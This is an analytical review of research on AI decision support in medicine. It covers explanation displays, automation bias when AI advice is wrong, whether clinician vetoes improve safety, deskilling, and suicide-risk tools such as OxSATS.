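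Any benefit probably didn't come from catching more errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the nearly bare diagnosis, but they accepted more of the correct ones (91 to 94 percent, compared with 81 to 90 percent). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses.

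The radiologists followed correct diagnoses 94.0 percent of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained an error and 90.8 percent of the time when it did not. If they had been using the explanation to check the diagnosis, errors in it should have made them more cautious. With only 20 cases, the small difference means little, but there is no sign that the errors had this effect.

The list of five diagnoses was a poor safeguard, although doctors are trained to consider several. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete, so a doctor stops looking for diseases that aren't on it. Hospitals can't assume that giving doctors more suggestions will help them consider other diseases.

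The two experiments had different results on which display makes doctors most accurate, but their results on errors were more similar. In both, written reasoning was not clearly better than an answer alone at helping doctors resist wrong advice.

### Showing the AI's answer first

An explanation may affect a doctor differently if she has already reached her own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see it immediately. Those who saw it immediately later reconsidered the case with the suggestion hidden, so everyone answered twice.

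Final accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was about the same in both orders. But Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its advice first. Seeing the AI first also tended to increase the share of deferential participants. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, when the AI gave written explanations. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that explanations presented first "produced particularly strong deference" even among physicians.

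These findings are compatible, because people who defer to an AI that is usually right can gain as much accuracy on some cases as they lose on others. But the 19-point increase is fragile. The study split 153 physicians across four displays and two orders, leaving about 19 in each group, so the increase amounts to three or four people. The measure of deference also counts physicians who didn't know the answer.

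Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that found the opposite, with suggestions improving accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but having little effect afterwards. An early suggestion can remind a doctor of a disease she would have missed, but it can also stop her from thinking of another. The better order may therefore depend on whether doctors are more likely to miss the right diagnosis on their own or to accept a wrong one from the AI.

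One compromise is for the doctor to record her own hypothesis before using the AI's suggestion to consider other possibilities. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, presents this as a possible alternative to more detailed explanations. It leaves the hospital with a record of the doctor's independent opinion, without which nobody could later tell whether she had agreed with the software or deferred to it.

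### Displays of contributions

The position that clinicians should see and adjust each input's contribution depends more on displays of those contributions than on written explanations. Studies of such displays mostly measure trust or acceptance. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), Hur and colleagues asked 63 surgeons and physicians to make decisions about blood products for surgery in written cases, before and after seeing software's advice. The participants accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with a chart of SHAP values.

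This suggests that doctors prefer reasons in medical terms, and a hospital with an accurate model might want them to accept the model's advice more often. But the study measured whether doctors accepted the advice, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation would also have counted as a success.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians to compare three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. One showed how much each factor contributed to the prediction, another gave a rule sufficient for the prediction, and the third showed changes to the patient's record that would take the patient out of the high-risk group. Clinicians said contributions increased their trust and understanding the most. Contributions also had the greatest influence on which signs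 clinicians ranked as most important.

That influence could be helpful or harmful. A nurse who sees a correct contribution might remember to take a rising breathing rate seriously, but one who sees a contribution like the asthma term in the pneumonia model might learn to treat a danger as reassuring. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians could tell correct contributions from misleading ones. The model rated all five patients as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high risk, so there were no false alarms to catch. About three-quarters of the clinicians preferred to see only the most important contributions. The model used 55 inputs, and a doctor who sees only the top five can't notice a mistake in the others.

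British research on QCancer, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, comes closer to testing an interpretable model. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Pálfi and colleagues gave family doctors a chart of each factor's relative weight, based on the formula's own coefficients. The chart did not increase the doctors' trust in the formula or their use of its advice. This is evidence against the idea that clinicians will accept a model more readily once they can see its weights. It doesn't show that the chart failed to help doctors catch errors, since a doctor who finds a fault should use the advice less.

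The doctors may not have understood the chart, so Rago and colleagues tested different formats with members of the public and medical students. They compared SHAP charts with a simpler method that reports how much the risk would change if one factor were normal. Participants said they understood and trusted the simpler method more. But in comparisons of individual formats, only its text version did better than the SHAP chart, so the wording apparently mattered more than the calculation.

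Even the text version can mislead. In one example, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing has an estimated 31.9 percent risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. According to the text, difficulty swallowing raised her risk by 30.8 percentage points and her age raised it by 28.7. The changes for all six factors add up to 108 points because the factors reinforce one another. Readers who feel they understand each sentence might still expect the changes to add up to her total risk.

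None of these studies directly tested whether contributions help clinicians notice a faulty model. Researchers could test this by giving doctors an additive model with a few known faults, some as obvious as the asthma term and others medically plausible. Half the doctors would see the contributions along with the risk estimate, and half would see only the estimate. Some of the estimates would have to be correct, because otherwise doctors could get a perfect score by rejecting all of them.

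### Differences between clinicians

An average can hide that an explanation helps some clinicians and hinders others. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine British sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the length of pregnancies from ultrasound images of the foetal head. They assessed 65 images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. They worked unaided in the first round, saw a model's estimates in the second, and also saw explanations in the third. The explanations matched parts of each image to similar parts of images from the model's training data.

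The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and then to 14.3 when explanations were added. The second drop could be due to chance. With explanations, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would improve, although those who found the explanations helpful tended to do better.

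One participant whose error rose by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. The model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days, so this participant gave up good advice because the explanations were unconvincing. Across the group, confidence rose slightly with explanations, but trust in the model did not. Appropriate reliance rose only from 65.8 to 69.2 percent, which could also be due to chance.

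The differences between individuals also need caution, because with ten participants some would improve and others get worse by chance. Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Sonographers normally measure the foetus instead of judging its age by eye, so they might respond differently to explanations of a task they know well.

Experience may affect how clinicians use an explanation even if it doesn't predict who benefits. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a system that plots a patient's estimated risk over time and shows which factors matter most. Clinicians can select a factor to see its history, and a language model writes a summary. The 16 participants, who worked in kidney medicine and obstetrics in China, reported a lower workload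 and more confidence with AICare than without AI. In screen recordings of 12 of them, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts challenging the model's logic.

It is unclear whether those challenges improved decisions. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight participants, who averaged 72.5 percent with AICare and 62.5 percent without it. Each judged five cases with the system and five without, so the difference is half a case per person and could easily be chance (P = 0.619). Accuracy rose among the five senior clinicians and fell among the three junior ones, but these groups are too small to support a conclusion. Because the comparison was with no AI at all, it also can't show whether any effect came from the explanations or the predictions. Greater confidence helps only if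 clinicians are right more often, or at least know when they are likely to be wrong.

### The wider evidence from imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported a positive effect, as did 23 of the 34 that explicitly measured clinical decisions. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Two of these reported a positive effect, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

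The count of positive results for decisions makes explanations look more useful than they are. Ud Din and colleagues include among these results a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with AI predictions and explanations. But accuracy reached 87.7 percent with the predictions alone, and the further 0.8 points with explanations were not significant. Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent of them at high risk of bias.

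Clinicians at a hospital can accept a model's predictions too often or too rarely, and an explanation that corrects one problem may worsen the other. In a study that compared SHAP with other explanations, clinicians accepted 86 percent of the predictions that researchers had deliberately made wrong. In another study, with 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less accurate. When 45 emergency physicians used an accurate AI with heat maps during real shifts, they did not change their diagnoses.

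Both studies that found a positive effect on safety used displays designed to prevent automatic agreement with the model. One display made the clinician slow down and think, and the other presented contrasting explanations. These results are encouraging, but two studies are too few to show that such designs would work in a busy clinic, where clinicians may come to resent the delay.

### What a clinician can check

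The experiments differ in too many ways to say for certain why their results conflict. Xu's physicians were much worse than the AI at their task, so they gained a lot by accepting its answer and had little need for reasons. Spitzer's radiologists were working in their own specialty and could compare each step with a description and a scan. Lay people lacked both the knowledge and the additional information to test a plausible explanation.

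Explanations may help most when a clinician can check them against the patient, which would explain much of this. A radiologist told that a patient has enlarged lymph nodes can look at the scan to see whether it is true. It is harder to check a claim that a mole looks irregular, because people disagree about what counts as irregular. One of Nicolson's participants complained that the model was analysing an area of the image that nobody could assess with the naked eye.

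Clinicians can still miss a model's error when they are able to check its explanation. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could have recognised that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis, but seeing it highlighted did not restore their accuracy. A clinician also needs time to examine the explanation and a reason to doubt the model's answer, and she may have neither if the model is usually right.

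Clinicians also cannot check some faults at the bedside, even in a fully interpretable model. In the self-harm case, the doctor can open the file and find that one of the recorded overdoses was another patient's. She can ask the man whether he lives with his sister. But nothing he tells her can show whether living with a relative should lower his log-odds by 0.2 or by 0.6, because that depends on what happened to thousands of other people. Individual clinicians are therefore better placed to catch wrong facts than wrong weights. To check the weights, a hospital needs people with the data and time to examine the whole model, like the team in Münster that spent four hours reviewing its model's curves.

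## Does leaving the decision to clinicians make diagnosis safer?

A hospital that leaves the decision to doctors expects them to catch the software's mistakes before they reach a patient. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a test of this in the summer of 2025 under conditions that should have favoured the doctors. The 44 participating physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ordinary references or recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since superseded. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

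Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered recommendations and 73.3 percent with the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 percent with the errors.

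These averages understate the harm because they include three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians' first choice was right in about 62 percent of those cases, almost 30 percentage points below the other group. The physicians still used their authority to overrule the software at times, since a doctor who copied it would have got all three of those cases wrong, assuming each planted error concerned the main diagnosis.

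Laura Zwaan, Taro Shimizu and Adam Rodman (co-author of the argument from responsibility) reply that any wrong information would have this effect. A doctor might do just as badly after reading a false statement in a referral letter. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether software that is wrong half the time is worse than none. An error harms the patient whatever its source, but if doctors are equally vulnerable to all wrong information, teaching them to distrust AI will help less than giving them the time and means to check facts.

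Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
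|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong 30 percent of the time, which is artificially high. It is unclear how a lower error rate would change the result, because rarer errors would mislead doctors less often but also give them less reason to check.

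*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also found that clinicians did much worse when AI was wrong. More experienced clinicians trusted AI less on average, which is sensible if they have less to gain from it. But clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations to reject, and a veto only works if they can.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

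A doctor who misses one error might still discover over time that the software is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

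The patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 percent recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each labeled group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
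|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices may have made the labels look right. In the first experiment, they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65 percent of that group recovered, compared with 48 percent of the other. A physician who compared only those totals would have concluded that the AI was right. In the second experiment, the two groups recovered equally often, but a physician who remembered only the treated patients who recovered would have recalled about 16 from one group and 8 from the other. A physician could find the error only by comparing treated and untreated patients within each group, and in the first experiment the average physician left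 only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

Vinas and colleagues asked about trust only in the first experiment, where physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after seeing all 60 patients. Those who rated it higher didn't follow the labels more closely, so hospitals may not be able to detect overreliance with a questionnaire.

The experiments probably exaggerate what would happen in a clinic, because the physicians had no medical history, examination or prior knowledge of the disease, and weren't told whether the AI had been validated. Deferring to the label was reasonable at first, but that doesn't justify giving a useless drug a rating of 67.6. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found similar results with members of the public, in a study that didn't present the labels as coming from AI. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that the problem extends beyond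 AI.

However, if doctors almost always treat the patients whom software recommends for treatment, they rarely see what would have happened without treatment. The pneumonia hospitals had the same problem with asthma. An individual doctor can't solve it by paying closer attention, but a hospital can pool the records of many doctors or run a trial.

### When a veto helps

A veto reduces errors only if the doctor stops more of them than she introduces, that is, when

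e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors that she catches, and s is the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Suppose she catches 40 percent of the errors and spoils 4 percent of the right answers. For 1,000 patients, the results with three different programs would be:

| Software's errors | Errors she stops | Errors she introduces | Errors left |
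|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
| 100 | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |

The same doctor prevents 48 errors with the first program and adds 18 with the last. Her veto prevents as many errors as it adds when the software makes about 91 errors per 1,000. Patients are still safest with the most accurate program, even though her veto makes its results worse. She may also catch a smaller share of its errors if the remaining ones are subtle.

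The results of Qazi and colleagues allow a rough estimate for real physicians. On the assumptions above, the physicians avoided about 62 percent of the planted errors, but gave a wrong first choice in 9.5 percent of cases when the advice was sound. At those rates, giving them the final say would improve accuracy if the software were wrong in more than about 13 percent of cases. When it was wrong in half of the cases, the physicians raised accuracy from 50 percent to 76 percent. The estimate comes from 44 people and six cases, and some of the physicians never looked at the software, so the 13 percent figure should not guide any hospital's policy.

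Doctors can also reject many correct AI answers. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested AI for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 percent of all cases. To offset this, they would have had to correct AI errors in another 16 percent of cases, which is impossible if the AI makes fewer errors than that. Experienced examiners changed more of their answers from right to wrong than the others did. Overall, examiners still did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI could do alone.

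Many alerts are false alarms that clinicians are supposed to dismiss, so a high override rate doesn't always mean that they are rejecting correct alerts. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12 to 38 percent. To interpret these rates, a hospital needs to know what happened to the patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed.

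Treatment decisions are harder to count, because a doctor can accept part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Some ignored it, some relied on it, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Others followed one part and adjusted or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. A hospital that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would misclassify these partial decisions. It would also struggle to identify errors, since experts often disagree about the best treatment for sepsis.

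### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study that prompted much of the recent research. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so those who did have it gained little from the model's better performance.

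Some of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for clinicians and AI to work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the clinician's, and criticise both. They tested this approach with 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, who had an hour to complete up to six cases from the earlier trial.

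| Who diagnosed the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Clinicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians did significantly better with AI, whether they or the AI went first. AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over clinicians with AI could be due to chance. Giving clinicians the final say may therefore have had no effect on accuracy, or may have reduced it somewhat. These results provide no evidence that clinicians improved on the AI alone.

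Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the 2024 result, because GPT-4 alone performed about as well in both trials. But only 8 percent of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. The 75 percent baseline came from the clinicians who answered before consulting the AI. Some of their later gain may have come from looking at the case again, and no group did so without AI.

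The AI's second opinion improved decisions far more often than it worsened them. Everett and colleagues gave up to four points per case for the final diagnosis and next steps. After clinicians saw the AI's opinion, their scores rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. Those 12 cases still matter because the clinicians were doing better before the AI's opinion contradicted or distracted them, and nobody knows how much harm such changes would cause real patients.

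*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 87 that directly compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 favoured clinicians with AI. This is good evidence that AI can help clinicians with the tasks researchers chose, but it doesn't show that clinicians help AI. Testing that requires knowing how the AI performs alone, which only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that made the comparison reported.

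Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Strong and colleagues, citing what is probably the same review, add that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams seldom do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. They also say that results depend on the clinician's expertise and how the work is divided.

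Some of the largest gaps between AI and physicians appear in difficult diagnostic cases. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, according to Medical Economics, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on another 56 cases, but those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Hospital doctors can use all three, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of replacing them. In a few studies physicians matched or beat AI, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and cases with atypical features.

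These results support deciding task by task who should have the final say. Strong and colleagues describe systems that pass cases to a clinician when her judgement is likely to help. Clinicians would give up their veto over routine cases and have more time for the others. But the software must be able to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and clinicians would never see cases where it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

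### Who goes first

The order in which doctor and software give their opinions affects how independent those opinions are. Xu's participants did worse on wrong advice when they saw it first. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, and found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders, but clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. One would expect this when the AI is usually right, and it is little evidence about safety when the AI is wrong.

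Everett and colleagues also found that the clinicians influenced the software. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3 percent of cases when the AI went first and in 48 percent when the AI had already received the clinician's answers, which the researchers had told it to disregard.

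A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get her own opinion back and become more confident in it. In the trial, 97 percent of clinicians in the group that answered first agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence. To prevent this, the software should analyse the case without access to the doctor's answer, and a separate step should then compare the two answers. This wouldn't help if an earlier note in the patient's record contained her diagnosis.

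### Losing the ability to disagree

A doctor can overrule software only if she can reach a different answer herself, and she may lose that ability if software does the work every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect adenomas in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after it. The share of patients in whom endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent of 795 to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

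The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study suggests that even established skills may fade quickly. But it was an observational comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier endoscopists may search less carefully. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in the later period, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. Loss of skill can't easily explain that, unless the AI made up for only part of it. The patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study also couldn't show whether detection would recover after a few weeks without AI, or whether doctors' diagnostic reasoning would decline in the same way as their habit of searching a screen.

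Other evidence is scarce. Strong and colleagues found that few of the 140 studies they reviewed mentioned loss of skill, and that none had followed clinicians over time to test for it systematically. This gap is serious because skill loss would weaken the veto gradually. In the earlier example, the doctor catches 40 percent of errors, and her veto breaks even when the software makes 91 errors per 1,000. If her catch rate falls to 20 percent, it breaks even at 167. With software that makes 100 errors per 1,000, her veto would go from slightly useful to harmful, and the hospital would not notice unless it tested her.

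Not everyone thinks that lost skills are worth preserving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, they can deal with many such complications without opening the abdomen. The comparison is reassuring if AI also becomes able to handle its own failures. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's errors is assuming that the AI can't do this, so it has to preserve the doctors' skill.

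Students may never learn to diagnose without AI. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies with different results. In one, students actively worked through cases with AI under supervision. In the other, which resembled an exam, even expert-checked AI answers brought no benefit. Ong and colleagues suggest that fluent, ready-made answers may leave students with shallower knowledge. If they are right, students should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and hospitals could ask qualified doctors to do the same for a sample of cases. Hospitals could also use the sample to check whether doctors' unaided accuracy was falling.

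### From written cases to clinics

Most of these experiments used written cases, which leave out much of a doctor's work. As Everett and colleagues point out, somebody had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the tests. Language models may also have an advantage with this format, because their training data often include similar cases.

A written case can't test the strongest argument for a veto, which is that the doctor may find out something that the software hasn't been given. If the case mentions that the man in the emergency department has given away his belongings, the software can use that fact too, and if the case omits it, the doctor can't discover it. Written cases therefore favour the software on this point. They may also make doctors look better than they would in practice, because the doctors have a quiet hour, no queue of patients and instructions from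 researchers to be critical.

AI can also gather information. Medical Economics reports that in 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged that Google's AMIE system took a good medical history 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for human physicians. Unlike the simulated patients, though, a man who wants to go home after an overdose may have several reasons to hide information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving physicians spoken suggestions while they questioned the patient. It, too, found signs of overreliance.

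Trials with real patients have had less dramatic results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. To check whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it. They did little better than chance, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are reassuring about blind copying, but they would have been the same if the specialists had never read the chatbot's report. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't plant errors in the report, so the trial can't show whether the specialists would have caught them.

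AI has also improved some real patients' treatment with little involvement from a doctor. In a 2023 randomised trial cited by Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting insulin involves frequent measurements and quick feedback, so mistakes show up within days, whereas an estimate of someone's risk of self-harm over the next year comes with neither frequent measurements nor quick feedback.

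Few studies measure whether patients end up healthier. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions that Strong and colleagues reviewed, four did. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission.

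Hospitals could fill part of this gap by monitoring their own software, but they may not be doing so. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the software after launch, though nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing. The sample is small, and some of the hospitals may have had arrangements that the researchers didn't mention. Even without formal oversight, a doctor could still override the software for her own patient.

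She couldn't find out whether her overrides were correct. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, concludes that researchers still need to work out which measurements should trigger action after launch, and how to track overreliance and loss of skill. A hospital could begin by following up every patient whose doctor overrode the software, along with a random sample of those whose doctor agreed with it. The overrides would show how many errors doctors stopped and how many they introduced, and the sample would help estimate how many they missed.

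## How could AI assessment harm or help the therapeutic relationship?

The last of the four claims supporting clinician authority is that it protects the therapeutic relationship. Software might damage that relationship because nobody can explain its result, because it makes the decision before a clinician has listened to the patient, or because it makes the patient feel like a score. These harms come from opacity, automation and scoring, and they need different remedies. An interpretable model addresses opacity, but it can still make a patient feel like a score, as even a transparent paper checklist can.

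| Source of harm | In the self-harm case | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The man asks why his risk is 20 percent, and the doctor can't tell him | A model whose calculation she can read |
| Automation | Software books his follow-up and closes the case before anyone has talked to him | A clinician who hears him out before deciding |
| Scoring | The doctor works through a list of yes-or-no questions and reads out the result | A conversation that goes beyond the list |

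Most of the evidence comes from interviews in which clinicians predict what would happen. They know their patients well but have an interest in protecting their own role. None of the interview studies below included patients.

### Assessment as treatment

Asking a patient about suicide can help him as well as measure his risk. A man who has told nobody about his thoughts may be relieved when a doctor asks about them calmly. NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, tells practitioners that building rapport during an assessment "is itself therapeutic and can enhance safety". If software takes over the assessment, or the doctor spends it filling in fields, the hospital still gets a risk assessment but the patient may lose the therapeutic benefit of the conversation.

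Weir and colleagues heard similar concerns from the 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors they interviewed. One psychiatrist said that people benefit from seeing a psychiatrist because "you feel heard, and you feel like that person understands you", and doubted that patients would still feel this way if the doctor relied on an algorithm's choice. But each participant responded to two or three hypothetical cases, in interviews that averaged 37 minutes. One case was a chatbot that provides therapy, so some of the concerns were about replacing therapists, a much bigger change than giving a doctor a risk estimate.

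It is unclear how much an assessment helps by itself. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* (Ouaret Sorr and Ryland, 2026) reports that senior clinicians stressed the therapeutic value of assessment, and states that randomised trials support them. However, the trial it cites tested a brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide, which involves more than an assessment.

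Many patients also never have the conversation with a clinician that AI might harm. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland cite a study of English hospitals in which up to 30 percent of patients who came in after self-harm had no psychosocial assessment. For those patients, a tool that prompted someone to talk to them would be an improvement. But a busy hospital could also use a low score from the same tool as a reason not to talk to a patient.

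### What clinicians made of OxSATS

OxSATS is a small statistical model rather than an opaque network, so it is a good test of whether scoring itself causes problems. It uses 11 facts about a patient who has self-harmed, including psychiatric history, any substance misuse and the method used, to estimate the risk of dying by suicide within 6 and 12 months. Its developers used the records of 53,172 Swedish patients, and anyone can use the calculator online. The 20 percent in the self-harm case was a risk of further self-harm, which is much more common than suicide, so OxSATS percentages are usually far lower.

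Ouaret Sorr and Ryland interviewed 15 clinicians from Britain's National Health Service for about an hour each. Most worked in emergency medicine or in liaison psychiatry, which provides psychiatric care in general hospitals. They assessed suicide risk daily, and none routinely used a tool that produces a score. Each tried OxSATS on two written cases.

Ten of the 15 participants found OxSATS easy to use, and 11 preferred a percentage to a label such as "low risk", because a percentage treats risk as a matter of degree. The interviewers also tried presenting the result as the number of similar patients out of 100 that the model predicts would die within six months, which participants liked. But ten worried that structured tools in general could detract from clinical reasoning and put the clinician's convenience ahead of the patient. Nine thought OxSATS left out too much about the patient,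 such as suicidal thoughts, recent events and social support. Community and liaison psychiatry clinicians warned that working through a checklist could undo the benefit patients get from feeling heard.

These complaints would apply even to a transparent model. If it showed how much each of the 11 facts contributed, the estimate would still not account for the patient's sister or his suicidal thoughts, and the doctor might spend even more of the interview on those facts.

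The clinicians rated how well OxSATS matched their own judgement at about 3.8 out of 5 for both cases. That rating is weak evidence of its accuracy, because they disagreed with one another about which facts mattered and even about which patient was at higher risk. Over half suspected that it underestimated the risk in the more serious case. They may all be right that a violent method deserves more weight, or the weight based on the Swedish records may be correct, and an interview can't settle which.

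Ouaret Sorr and Ryland overstate their findings when they conclude that clinicians already recognise and actively manage the risks of such tools. Their participants were mostly senior, had only just been introduced to the tool, and were describing how they would use it. The participants were more worried about inexperienced colleagues. Some also saw OxSATS as a possible way to screen out lower-risk patients, the use that English guidance most firmly opposes.

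### The dispute over predicting suicide

In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, told clinicians not to use risk tools or categories of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also told them not to use either method to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. NHS England repeated these rules in 2025 and applied its own guidance to all mental health practitioners. An English doctor who followed the rules would not use the 20 percent figure to decide whether to admit the man after his overdose.

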